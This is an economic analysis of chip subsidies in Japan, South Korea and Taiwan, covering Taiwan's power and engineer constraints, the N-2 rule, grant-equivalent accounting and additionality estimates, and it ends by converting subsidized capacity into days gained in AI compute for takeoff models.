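Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and now gets about half its electricity from imported natural gas. Offshore wind farms have been late and expensive. In an August 2025 referendum, most voters supported restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The economics ministry later said a restart was technically feasible but that safety inspections would probably take about two years. The restarted plant could supply close to 2 gigawatts, enough for about two-thirds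 of the electricity TSMC used in 2024.

For several years the state-owned utility, Taipower, sold electricity below cost, which subsidized every customer, including TSMC. By the end of 2024 Taipower had accumulated losses of more than NT$400 billion. But the government raised industrial electricity prices sharply, and TSMC's chief financial officer said in October 2024 that the company would soon pay more for power in Taiwan than anywhere else it operates. The state now helps TSMC more by providing a reliable power connection than by keeping prices low.

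Electricity supply also affects where chipmakers can build. In 2024, Taipower stopped accepting applications for large data centers in much of northern Taiwan, where demand exceeds local generation. This leaves more power for fabs, but it also shows that the northern grid has little to spare. TSMC has not publicly cancelled a Taiwanese fab for lack of power. Power shortages are a greater risk for fabs that open near 2030, when several new sites will be running at once.

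The government has also begun to classify chips and AI as high-energy industries and has started a project to cut their emissions, according to *Taiwan classifies semiconductors, AI as high-energy industries, launches decarbonization project* (Chuang, 2026). TSMC aims to use only renewable electricity by 2040. To meet that goal while it expands, it has to buy a large part of Taiwan's new wind and solar power, which leaves less for smaller companies.

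### Engineers

About 5,000 people a year finish a chip-related master's degree or doctorate. The science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told the legislature on December 8 that this was still not enough. 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026) also reports that the number of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics fell by almost a third in 19 years, from 135,000 to 91,500, according to Liu Shu-pin, an opposition legislator.

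Taiwan has had very few births for decades, so money alone can't quickly fix its shortage of engineers. The government has funded new chip institutes at universities and plans to train more people abroad, near TSMC's foreign fabs. It also uses the tax system to keep engineers in Taiwan. From 2027, employees can defer tax on up to NT$10 million of company stock a year, twice the earlier limit, according to the financial news site 鉅亨網.

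Fabs abroad make Taiwan's worker shortage worse at first because TSMC sends experienced staff to start them. Premier Cho Jung-tai said companies should train local workers because Taiwan could not supply everyone those fabs need.

### Keeping the newest nodes at home

The government wants TSMC to introduce each new node in Taiwan and keep its foreign fabs two generations behind. Officials call this the N-2 rule, where N is the newest node in production. Wu said the number in each node's name is about 0.7 times the previous one, so 3nm is followed by 2nm and then 1.4nm. A foreign fab may therefore make 3nm chips once Taiwan makes 1.4nm chips.

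TSMC's schedule does not quite fit the rule. Its second Arizona fab is due to start volume production at 3nm in the third quarter of 2027. Wu said that Taiwan would begin 1.4nm production in the second half of that year, but TSMC's date for mass production is 2028. He may have meant trial production, in which case Arizona will be only one generation behind Taiwan for some months. The second Kumamoto fab should comply, as it will start making 3nm chips in December 2028.

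Wu also admitted that the rule isn't written in any law. Liu objected that without a legal basis or penalties, companies could move their technology abroad if Taiwan became unstable. Cho called the arrangement an understanding between the government and the industry. Wu pointed to the state's contact with TSMC through its seat on the company's board, but that is only one of ten seats and can't block a decision.

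The government has more power through its review of companies' investments abroad. In June 2024, it let TSMC put another $10.26 billion into its second fabs in Kumamoto and Arizona, partly because TSMC makes its most advanced chips in Taiwan, according to Wang's *TSMC obtains approval for US$10.26bn investment*. By September 2026, it had approved $44 billion of TSMC investment in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). Most of the $265 billion that TSMC has pledged there has yet to go through review.

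The legislature strengthened this review in 2025. Regfollower reports that companies will need approval before making certain foreign investments, but the amended statute lets the cabinet set the starting date. When TSMC expanded its Arizona plans in July 2026, the cabinet again promised to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

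TSMC would probably introduce new nodes at home even without the rule. Its research engineers work close to the first fab for each node and can solve problems there much faster than from another continent. The rule matters more when TSMC wants to copy a working process abroad. Under a strict N-2 rule, foreign fabs could not make 2nm chips until Taiwan made 1nm chips, probably in 2030 or later. Most of Nvidia's newest products may use 2nm by 2028, so shortages of land or power in Taiwan could limit the supply of the best AI chips even if TSMC had empty buildings in Arizona.

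### Tax relief for a profitable company

Critics of Article 10-2 have argued since 2022 that it mainly helps large chipmakers such as TSMC, while medium-sized companies get nothing. The thresholds support their case by excluding companies that might need the money more. TSMC also had little need of help, since it paid only about 11% of its pre-tax profit in income tax in 2022, before the new credits began. That share has since risen to about a sixth.

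Wang Mei-hua, then economics minister, answered that the law favored no industry and that suppliers would grow along with the companies that received the credits. She also linked economic stability to national security. The ministry's other main argument was that Taiwan had to keep pace with incentives in the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan Legislature adopts amendment to Statute for Industrial Innovation by three readings* (2023).

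Foreign governments gave TSMC about NT$147 billion over two years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC gets NT$147 billion aid from U.S., Japan, Germany, China* (2025). That averages about NT$74 billion a year, similar to the most TSMC could have received in Taiwanese credits for 2025. But the foreign money supports a few fabs, while the Taiwanese credits are spread over most of TSMC's production and research. Taiwan therefore pays far less per wafer, so its credits are unlikely to be what keeps TSMC at home.

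Taiwan also gets much more from TSMC than it gives up. The company paid NT$202 billion in taxes worldwide in 2024, almost 95% of it in Taiwan, according to Chen and Hsiao's *TSMC reports US$6.63 billion in global tax payments for 2024*. Critics can fairly reply that most of this revenue would exist without the tax credits, and that the money spent on them could instead pay for grid connections or training, which TSMC can't easily buy for itself. The legislature will have to revisit the credits before they expire in 2029. A fab that TSMC starts on a new site in 2027 may install much of its equipment after that date.

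## How much of the new capacity depends on state money?

Rapidus would not exist without the Japanese state, and TSMC would probably not make 3nm chips in Kumamoto without Japanese grants. South Korea's memory fabs and TSMC's fabs in Taiwan would mostly go ahead without subsidies. Even when a subsidy determines where a company builds a fab, much of the output replaces chips the company would have made elsewhere. By the rough estimates below, 40% to 80% of whatever Rapidus manages to produce adds to world supply. The share is about 5% to 30% for TSMC's 3nm capacity in Kumamoto, 3% to 15% for Korea's new memory capacity and at most 3% for TSMC's capacity in Taiwan.

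### Three countries on one scale

Grant equivalents put the three countries' grants, loans and tax credits on one scale. For a loan that a company repays in one sum after n years, the formula is

grant equivalent = L × (m − i) × [1 − (1 + m)^(−n)] / m

Cheaper borrowing with state help is worth the interest the company saves, discounted at the rate it would pay without that help. Suppose a state guarantee lets Rapidus borrow ¥1 trillion for ten years at 3%, when banks would otherwise charge 8%. Rapidus saves ¥50 billion a year, which is worth ¥336 billion today. If an established memory maker borrows the same amount for the same period at 4% instead of 5%, the help is worth only ¥77 billion.

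The value of a tax credit depends on when the company can use it. A large South Korean company that buys 1 trillion won of chipmaking equipment earns a credit of 200 billion won. The credit is worth the full amount if the company owes enough tax to use it immediately, but about 173 billion won, at a 5% discount rate, if the company has to wait three years.

The table applies these methods to each country's main programs.

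| | Factories | Research | Total per year | Share of GDP | Supported firms' capital spending | Support as a share of that spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, fiscal 2026 budgets | $4.1 billion | $4.0 billion | $8.1 billion | 0.2% | about $14 billion | 56% |
| South Korea, rough estimate for 2025 | $6.6 billion | $4.5 billion | $11.1 billion | 0.6% | about $45 billion | 25% |
| Taiwan, upper estimate for 2025 | $0.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion | 0.3% | $41 billion | 7% |

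The Japanese row includes planned fab grants, research money for Rapidus and half the value of the state's June 2026 purchase of Rapidus shares, on the assumption that the shares are worth half their price. It excludes loan guarantees and grants to suppliers. The capital spending figure is an estimate based on the usual grant rates and Rapidus's budget.

The South Korean row is the least certain. It is based on assumed spending by Samsung and SK hynix of 60 trillion won a year on fabs at home, 70% of it on eligible equipment, and another 20 trillion won a year on eligible research. It also includes about 400 billion won a year for the value of cheap loans. The companies probably invested more in 2026, which would raise the credit in proportion. The Taiwanese row covers only TSMC's tax credits but compares them with the company's worldwide capital spending.

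South Korea gives the most relative to its economy, while Japan gives by far the most relative to what the supported firms invest. Japan's high share comes largely from Rapidus, which has hardly any other funding. Excluding Rapidus, the Japanese state pays a little over a third of the cost of the fabs it supports.

Press comparisons often mistakenly count company pledges as state spending. The 896 trillion won ($670 billion) that companies have pledged for South Korea's southwestern cluster is about 60 times the yearly support in the table. They also often count awards as payments, as DIGITIMES did in September 2025 with the ¥1.2 trillion maximum for TSMC's two Kumamoto fabs. Some totals count the same money three times, when parliament budgets it, when a ministry awards it and when an agency pays it.

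### What economists have measured

The investment a subsidy adds is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. Where many companies apply for support, economists can compare those that narrowly qualified with those that narrowly missed. They can also compare investment in eligible and ineligible equipment after a tax credit changes. Neither method works well for advanced chips. Japan has certified only seven fab plans, from three companies, which is too few for the first comparison. South Korea raised its tax credit shortly before a memory boom that would have increased investment anyway, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

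Another approach is to model the whole industry with and without the subsidies. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of such methods, describes a study in which an economist inferred the size of subsidies to Chinese shipyards from companies' behavior, then calculated what producers in China and other countries would have done without them. The method assumes that the subsidies were unexpected and permanent. That would be a poor assumption for Japan or Taiwan, where chipmakers negotiate with governments for years and know when a program will end.

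In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) are building a model of this kind for chips. They use confidential data on foundries' prices and sales from 2004 to 2019 to estimate each foundry's costs, and treat any cost advantage that a country's technology and experience cannot explain as a production subsidy. They have not yet published the simulation that removes the subsidies, so their work doesn't provide an estimate of how much capacity depends on them. The data also end before the current programs began, and the model covers foundries but not memory makers.

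Goldberg and colleagues' results so far put the learning rate at about 22%, which by the usual definition means that unit costs fall by 22% each time total past output doubles. Experience with one product also lowers the cost of others, and some of the benefit reaches foundries abroad, probably through shared customers, equipment suppliers and technology licenses. A subsidized fab could therefore make later fabs cheaper, including some in other countries. But the researchers point out that companies can keep their knowledge to themselves, in which case foreign rivals mainly lose business.

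The same paper counts 58 chip policies in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022. China spent the most in total, but South Korea spent the most relative to the size of its economy, with $51 of support over the whole period for every $1,000 of average yearly GDP, compared with $42 in China. Goldberg and colleagues count loans and equity at face value because they want to measure how much money governments direct toward chips instead of other uses. They count tax credits at the amount the government intended, regardless of what companies later claimed.

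South Korea's lead depends almost entirely on one entry, the $72 billion Korean New Deal of 2021, a broad recovery plan that also paid for digital services and green energy. Without it, South Korea's figure would be about $4 per $1,000 of GDP. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that South Korean chipmakers received more help than Chinese ones.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has used company accounts to build a database of grants, tax concessions and cheap loans to the largest firms in 15 industries. Chip subsidies averaged just over 2% of revenue from 2005 to 2024, though Chinese chipmakers received nearly 10% in 2021 and 2022. TSMC's Taiwanese tax credits come to at most 2.4% of the parent company's revenue, close to the world average. Companies based in Japan and South Korea got most of their support through tax concessions. The database does not yet include equity, so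 it would miss Japan's investment in Rapidus shares.

The two approaches differ most on Taiwan. Goldberg and colleagues found no Taiwanese chip policy because their source records only new measures, and Taiwan relied on existing ones until 2023. The OECD's older study of 21 chip companies, *Measuring distortions in international markets*, put total support at over $50 billion between 2014 and 2018 and identified Taiwan as one of the major providers. Goldberg and colleagues object to how the OECD study valued equity. Because the study checked each year whether a company earned a normal return, a new fab that loses money at first and earns it back later would look subsidized.

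A 2026 OECD report estimates that subsidies account for about 22% of the market share that growing firms gained between 2005 and 2023, and almost 60% for Chinese firms. These figures cover all 15 industries in the report, not just chips. They also don't measure new capacity, since one company can gain market share only if another loses it. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, adds that financial support alone does not explain China's results, because Chinese firms also had state-directed credit, public orders and a large home market.

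### The boom in Kyushu

The best regional evidence comes from Kyushu, the southern Japanese island that includes Kumamoto. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* that the island's chip output had risen 60% during TSMC's expansion. Investment and hiring have also risen sharply. Kyushu Financial Group, a local bank cited by Taipei Times, counted 171 companies that had made new investments between November 2021 and September 2024, up from 90 a year earlier.

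Forecasts of the total effect vary widely. The bank expected chip companies to add ¥11.2 trillion to Kumamoto prefecture's economy over ten years, almost double its estimate from the year before. In 2025, DIGITIMES reported a forecast of ¥23 trillion for the chip supply chain across Kyushu. That would average ¥2.3 trillion a year, or nearly 5% of the island's yearly production, which METI Kyushu, the ministry's regional office, puts at ¥48 trillion.

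The ¥23 trillion forecast includes all the activity connected with the fabs, even activity that would have happened without them, so it does not show that each yen of the ¥1.2 trillion in subsidies produces 19 yen of benefit. Kyushu had a large chip industry before TSMC arrived, and world demand for chips rose over the same years. Workers and suppliers may also have moved from other parts of Japan.

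Some companies around TSMC have their own subsidies. Sumco, which makes blank wafers, is investing ¥225 billion in a new site in Saga prefecture and can receive up to ¥75 billion from METI, according to a 2024 DIGITIMES report. An estimate that counts Sumco's investment as a result of TSMC's grant should also include the ¥75 billion in the cost. The site is due to start production by 2029 and could help fabs outside Japan, since Sumco sells wafers worldwide.

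Wang reports that local suppliers have captured only a limited share of the new spending. The newsletter Japan FinTech Observer attributes this to a gap between TSMC's global purchasing standards and what local companies can offer. A foundry that wants a new fab to work like its existing ones has good reason to buy the same machines and chemicals from the same suppliers.

Japan's grants probably brought a fab and many suppliers to Kyushu, judging by the timing in Kumamoto. This case provides little evidence about AI chips, because TSMC's first fab there makes only older logic chips.

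### When does a subsidy change a company's decision?

A company should build a fab if the profits it expects, valued in today's money, exceed the cost. A subsidy that covers a share s of the cost changes the decision only when

(1 − s) × cost < value of expected profits < cost

A subsidy changes whether a company builds a fab only if the expected profits fall between the subsidized cost and the full cost. If profits are expected to be higher than that, the company would have built the fab anyway, and if lower, it won't build even with the subsidy. The same subsidy can therefore matter a great deal in a weak market but make little difference in a strong one.

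Rapidus is the clearest case of dependence on the state. The state has committed about 15 times as much as all private shareholders combined, and no bank has shown that it would finance the fab without a guarantee. Between 95% and 100% of Rapidus's capacity depends on public money.

The dependence of **TSMC in Kumamoto** on state money is less clear. TSMC had little reason to build in Japan before the government offered to pay almost half the cost of the first fab. It has made further capacity at the second fab conditional on more support, though that may be partly a bargaining position. But Sony, Denso and Toyota invested their own money because they wanted a supplier nearby, and TSMC needs more sites as land and power become scarce in Taiwan. A reasonable estimate is that 60% to 90% of the 3nm capacity depends on state money.

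**Korean memory fabs** depend much less on subsidies. If equipment makes up 70% of a fab's cost, the 20% tax credit lowers the total cost by 14%. Economists who study investment taxes have often found that a 1% fall in the cost of capital goods raises investment by 0.5% to 1%. At that rate, the credit would raise investment by 7% to 14% and account for about 7% to 12% of the new capacity. Allowing for the uncertainty in those estimates and for the cheap loans widens that share to between 5% and 20%.

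Samsung's behavior supports a low estimate of how much capacity depends on state money. It halted work on its fifth Pyeongtaek fab less than a year after parliament had nearly doubled the tax credit, so the credit was too small to outweigh weak sales. Samsung probably didn't need the credit once prices rose.

The companies depend on the state far more for power, water and permits than for money, as the long delay at Yongin showed. But they pay for most of these services, so this dependence differs from needing a subsidy. A government that wanted more memory by 2030 would probably get more by speeding up grid connections than by raising tax credits.

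**TSMC in Taiwan** would invest almost as much without its tax credits. Taiwan's 2023 law added credits worth at most about 4% of the company's capital spending in 2025. Under the same assumptions about how companies respond, those credits account for no more than 4% of its investment, and probably less while TSMC has more orders than it can fill. The estimated range is 0% to 5%. Like the South Korean estimate, this one excludes land, power and water.

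Micron's plant in Hiroshima falls between these cases. Japan is paying for about a third of the latest expansion, enough to influence where Micron builds. But Micron already had engineers and production lines there, and memory prices were high enough to justify new fabs somewhere. Perhaps 30% to 70% of the expansion depends on Japan's grant.

### New fabs or moved fabs?

These percentages describe the effect on each country's capacity. To find the effect on the world's capacity, one also has to subtract the production that a subsidized fab displaces elsewhere:

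new world capacity = national additionality × (1 − displacement)

A subsidized fab may use machines, engineers or money that other fabs would have had. Displacement is the capacity those fabs lose as a result, as a share of the capacity the subsidy adds. Suppose 75% of the capacity at Kumamoto depends on Japanese grants, and TSMC would have installed 80% of that 75% in Tainan or Arizona if Japan had paid nothing. The world then gains only 15% of the fab's capacity.

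| Case | Depends on state money | Displaced elsewhere | New capacity for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus | 95–100% | 20–60% | about 40–80% |
| TSMC in Kumamoto, 3nm | 60–90% | 65–90% | about 5–30% |
| Korean memory fabs | 5–20% | 25–50% | about 3–15% |
| TSMC in Taiwan | 0–5% | 40–70% | 0–3% |

The displacement figures are judgments, and the supply of machines affects all of them. Rapidus's full plan would require at least eight or nine EUV machines, which other fabs would have to do without in a year when ASML sells out. Over several years, Rapidus's orders could persuade ASML to expand, which would make the displacement much smaller. Subsidized buyers may also push up equipment prices, so that some of the public money goes to equipment makers instead of new capacity.

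Rapidus displaces less capacity elsewhere than TSMC's Kumamoto fab does, because most of its money and many of its engineers would not otherwise have gone to a leading-edge fab. The 40% to 80% estimate applies only to wafers that Rapidus produces. If its 2nm process fails, other chipmakers will have lost the use of its machines for several years without any added supply from Rapidus.

TSMC can use the same machines and experienced staff in Taiwan, Arizona or Japan, so much of the capacity at Kumamoto displaces capacity it would have added elsewhere. Some of it is additional because cleanrooms and sites are scarce too. If TSMC had machines ready in 2028 but no finished building in Taiwan, the building in Kumamoto would add wafers that nobody else could make.

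Memory fabs in different countries compete less directly, because Samsung and SK hynix have enough cash to build both at home and abroad. An extra Korean fab doesn't necessarily mean one fewer in another country. But the two companies still buy from the same equipment suppliers as Micron, and their new output lowers the price Micron can expect for its own.

A government may be satisfied with a subsidy that only changes where a fab is built. Bown and Wang (2024) describe the concentration of chip production in a few parts of East Asia as a major reason for recent policy, and building a fab elsewhere can reduce the risk from that concentration without raising world output. But a forecast of AI progress will overstate the supply of chips if it counts every subsidized wafer as an addition to world output.

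### How the United States attracts fabs

The three countries' subsidies compete with American tariffs and tax credits. In January 2026, the United States put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips. It covers logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth but exempts those for American data centers (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). According to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026), computer equipment worth $143.2 billion entered the country largely free of the tariff in the first half of the year.

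So far, companies have therefore moved production mainly to avoid tariffs they might face later. The Commerce Department was due to review the data center exemption by July 1 but had published nothing by late August. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Tariffs proposed in November over foreign overproduction leave out chips. *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) reports that South Korean chips are left out because they already fall under a separate tariff. For Taiwan, the proposal also exempts computers and servers, according to SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*.

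The United States also offers a 35% tax credit for chip factories. On $10 billion of eligible spending, a company gets $3.5 billion in the United States, $2 billion in South Korea and $500 million in Taiwan. Higher American construction costs offset some of the difference. Projects must begin construction by December 31, 2026 to qualify, which gives companies a reason to start American fabs before Asian ones. *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026) reports that two senators introduced a bill on November 19 to extend the deadline by five years. If Congress lets the credit lapse, South Korea and Taiwan will find it easier to keep new projects at home.

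Trade agreements add to this pressure in different ways:

- **Japan** agreed in 2025 to finance up to $550 billion of investment in the United States, in chips and other industries, through state-backed equity, loans and guarantees. The United States promised that its chip tariffs on Japan would be no higher than on any other country.
- **South Korea** agreed to $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) promises chip tariff terms no less favorable than those in a future agreement covering at least as much chip trade. Taiwan is the obvious partner for such an agreement.
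- **Taiwan** signed its agreement in January 2026. Its companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and the Taiwanese state is to provide at least $250 billion of credit guarantees for further investment, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026).

Taiwan's agreement ties tariff relief to building American factories. While a Taiwanese company builds an American fab, it can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of the chip tariff. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A fab planned for 20,000 wafers a month would cover imports of 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The relief is worth little while data center chips are exempt, but could be worth billions of dollars a year to TSMC's customers if the exemption ends. Because South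 Korea's terms depend on an agreement like Taiwan's, Samsung and SK hynix may eventually have to build in the United States to get similar relief.

One of the two $250 billion figures is company investment, and the other is debt guaranteed by Taiwan's government, which would have to cover it only if borrowers defaulted. If companies used all of the guarantees and saved one percentage point of interest for ten years, the grant equivalent would be about $19 billion. That is nearly seven times TSMC's estimated yearly tax credits in Taiwan, and it would support factories in the United States. TSMC can already borrow at low interest rates, so the guarantees matter more to smaller suppliers that want to follow it to Arizona.

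It is harder to say how much investment the agreements have moved. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January agreement for TSMC's larger Arizona plan, which now includes 12 fabs and packaging plants. Newtalk reported that Taiwan's cabinet called the expansion the company's own response to world demand and said TSMC was expanding in Taiwan too. Both governments have political reasons for their accounts. In September, Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026) reported plans for another $20 billion of Taiwanese investment in the United States, mainly from chip companies, their suppliers and makers of AI servers.

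Press reports in July 2025 suggested that TSMC had delayed its second Kumamoto fab partly to expand faster in the United States. TSMC said its American plans would not affect its investments elsewhere. The fab's later schedule is consistent with the reports, but TSMC's decision to redesign the fab for 3nm chips could also explain it.

Because of American incentives, more fabs might leave if Asian governments stopped paying subsidies. This makes the subsidies more important to the countries that pay them, but not to world output. If Japan and the United States bid against each other for the same TSMC fab, both can spend more without increasing the total number of wafers produced.

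A broad tariff could also reduce demand for AI chips. Stan cites an industry association's estimate that ending the data center exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association represents technology companies that would pay the tariff, so its estimates are probably high.

### Could the estimates be too low or too high?

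The first argument that more of the new capacity depends on state money is historical. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that governments were critical to the early growth of the chip industry in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. TSMC began with state capital and a state-built fab. A 1987 estimate of the capacity added by that money would have counted one small foundry and missed almost all of what the investment later produced. Rapidus could have similar long-term effects if it succeeds, though it is starting much closer to the technological frontier than TSMC did and faces a far stronger market leader.

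Companies also have good reason to build less than their customers want, because an empty fab can cost its owner billions, while a shortage mostly hurts the customers. Governments can get chipmakers to build more by taking on part of the risk. Grants do this better than tax credits, which help little in a year without profits. If a glut follows the present boom, Japan's grants could keep some projects alive that South Korea's tax credit would not.

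The argument that less of the new capacity depends on subsidies rests on chipmakers' current profits. The $8 billion that TSMC added to its 2026 spending plans in July exceeds the estimated subsidy for the second Kumamoto fab, which is roughly $5.5 billion to $6.3 billion and would arrive over several years. SK hynix and Samsung have even higher profits to reinvest. When customers will buy everything a company can make, the company is usually short of buildings, machines and engineers, and extra cash does little to provide them quickly.

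The case that less of the new capacity depends on state money is stronger for fabs that open before 2030, except for Rapidus. Companies chose most of those projects during a shortage, and several were under way before the latest support. While the boom lasts, the estimates for South Korea and Taiwan are more likely to be too high than too low. The reverse may be true for projects that companies plan during the next slump.

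A small percentage can still mean a lot of capacity. If South Korea doubles its DRAM production by adding a million wafers per month, and 5% of that adds to world capacity, the gain is 50,000 wafers per month. That is more than the 40,000 that METI lists for Micron's latest award in Hiroshima.

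## How far do the programs move the compute limit in takeoff models?

On central assumptions, AI chip output around 2030 reaches a given level one to two weeks earlier with the Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese programs than without them. If almost everything went well, the gain would be about six weeks. For a takeoff that ends before 2029, the gain would be a few days at most, because the largest subsidized fabs will not have opened by then.

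### Kumamoto's 6,000 wafers

TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto is the simplest case, because METI has approved an exact capacity of 6,000 3nm wafers a month from December 2028. The calculation below assumes that every wafer carries dies for Nvidia's Rubin and that other plants supply enough memory and packaging. It also treats 2029 as a full year of production, although hardly any finished chips will reach customers before the middle of that year. All three assumptions probably overstate the subsidy's effect.

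World output in 2029 is harder to estimate. Chipmakers added about 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. Dean expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year. The lower rate seems a better central guess for the next three years because TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. At that rate, chipmakers would add 24 million × 2.25³, or about 273 million H100-equivalents, in 2029.

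TSMC's packaging plans suggest that this is achievable. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산* (정승필, 2026) reports talk of raising CoWoS capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. At 1.5 packaging wafers per logic wafer, that would be enough for 173,000 wafers of Rubin dies a month, or about 300 million H100-equivalents a year.

| Kumamoto's first phase in 2029 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
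| Wafers per year | 72,000 | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Working logic dies | 2.2 million | 2.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Finished accelerators | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.7 million |
| H100-equivalents | 8.6 million | 10.4 million | 14.7 million |
| Share of world output | 3.1% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Part that is new to the world | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Rise in world output | 0.16% | 0.57% | 1.6% |

The additionality estimate matters far more than the yield. In the central column, the fab makes 10.4 million H100-equivalents, but the subsidy adds only 1.6 million of them. TSMC would have made the rest without it, either in Kumamoto or elsewhere.

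Growth in the rest of the industry matters almost as much. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's 3nm and 5nm wafers in 2025, or roughly 400,000 wafers. Kumamoto's 72,000 would have been almost a fifth of that. By 2029 its share is less than 4%. If TSMC never expands the fab or improves what it makes there, the share falls to 1.7% in 2030 and 0.8% in 2031.

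If Japan paid for a second phase that raised capacity to 15,000 wafers a month by 2029, the central estimate of the rise in world output would be only 1.4%.

### From extra chips to time gained

Takeoff models care about when the world reaches a certain amount of compute, so a rise in output has to become a number of days. Suppose output grows by a factor G every year, and a subsidy makes it higher by a fraction x from some date onward. The world then reaches any later level earlier by

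time gained = ln(1 + x) / ln(G) years

The formula uses logarithms because output multiplies by G each year. With the subsidies, output is higher by a factor of 1 + x, and the formula gives the time output would take to grow by that factor without them. With x = 5% and G = 2.25, the gain is 0.0488 / 0.811 = 0.060 years, or about 22 days. For Kumamoto, the gain is 2.6 days under the central estimate, less than one day under the low estimate, and about seven days under the high estimate.

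A lasting rise in the growth rate would do much more. If G were 5% higher every year, at 2.36 instead of 2.25, the world would reach ten times today's output 59 days earlier and a hundred times today's output 118 days earlier. The gain keeps growing because the higher rate compounds, whereas a one-time 5% rise in output brings every later output level forward by the same 22 days.

A single fab raises capacity once, and the effect is weak because the fab's share of the total shrinks as the rest of the industry grows. To raise the growth rate, governments would have to add more extra capacity each year than the year before. No government has planned anything like that beyond about 2031.

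### Rapidus and Korean memory

The same method works for Rapidus and for South Korea's target of doubling its DRAM capacity, with two changes. First, their AI output comes later, so the comparison uses world output in 2030 for Rapidus (615 million H100-equivalents) and in 2031 for South Korea (1.38 billion). Second, wafers will carry better chips than Rubin by then. Dean puts the improvement at a factor of 1.35 a year, so the table's figures for computing power per wafer rise by that factor for each year after 2029.

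| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus: H100-equivalents in 2030 | 1.7 million | 9.5 million | 59 million |
| Rapidus: share of world output | 0.3% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| Rapidus: part that is new to the world | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Rapidus: time gained | half a day | 4 days | 33 days |
| Korea: share of extra DRAM wafers used for HBM | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Korea: H100-equivalents the memory could support in 2031 | 226 million | 361 million | 542 million |
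| Korea: share of world output | 16% | 26% | 39% |
| Korea: part that is new to the world | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Korea: time gained | 2 days | 9 days | 26 days |

For Rapidus, the high column assumes that the company reaches its full planned capacity of 25,000 wafers a month and uses them all for AI accelerators at a 60% yield. The low column assumes that the fab stays at its initial capacity with a 20% yield. Rapidus's reported trouble with SRAM is a reason to take the low column seriously. The central column lies between the low case and a fab that uses half its wafers for AI at a 40% yield.

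Rapidus therefore has the widest range of possible gains of any project. If it carried out its full plan and 60% of the output were new, which is unlikely by 2030, the gain would be 25 days, more than any other Japanese project could produce.

Korea's extra memory would be a large part of what the world needs, but Samsung and SK hynix would build most of it anyway. Epoch AI reports that large buyers have offered to finance new production lines for SK hynix and to cover the cost of its EUV machines. A tax credit changes little when customers offer that kind of money, so the 3% in the low column may be more accurate than the 15% in the high column.

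The total should also include two smaller contributions. Micron's expansion in Hiroshima could gain about three days in 2030 if all of its 40,000 wafers a month went to HBM and 15% of them were a net addition to world supply. TSMC's tax credits in Taiwan account for at most 3% of its new capacity. If half of its advanced capacity in 2030 is added after 2026, the credits gain between zero and about a week.

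A finished chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the days gained from each can't be added together. On central assumptions, the programs add about 1.7% to the world's AI logic in 2030 and 2.5% to its memory in 2031. The gain is about a week if logic wafers limit output and eleven days if memory does. If packaging does, the gain is close to zero, because hardly any of the three governments' money pays for high-volume packaging lines.

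### Sensitivity to world growth

Faster growth makes every gain smaller, since the world needs less time to make up the difference.

| Rise in output | Growth of 1.69-fold a year | 2.25-fold | 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 34 days | 22 days | 19 days |
| 10% | 66 days | 43 days | 38 days |

If annual growth in compute fell to 1.69-fold after 2027, the central estimate of the gain from Rapidus would be 15 days instead of 4. That rate combines Dean's forecasts for those years of 1.25-fold growth in chip production and a 1.35-fold increase from better chips. Slower growth makes the gain larger because each percent of added compute equals more days of growth, and because the subsidized fab makes up a larger share of a smaller world supply.

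World output in 2027 could also be much higher than the trend suggests, because Rubin has much more computing power per wafer than the chips it replaces. If TSMC reaches a packaging capacity of 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and uses all of it for Rubin, output in 2027 would be about 150 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the trend. Actual output will be lower than that because Google's and Amazon's chips take a large part of the capacity, and memory may run out first. Still, the trend estimate is fairly clearly too low, and higher world output would make the subsidized share smaller.

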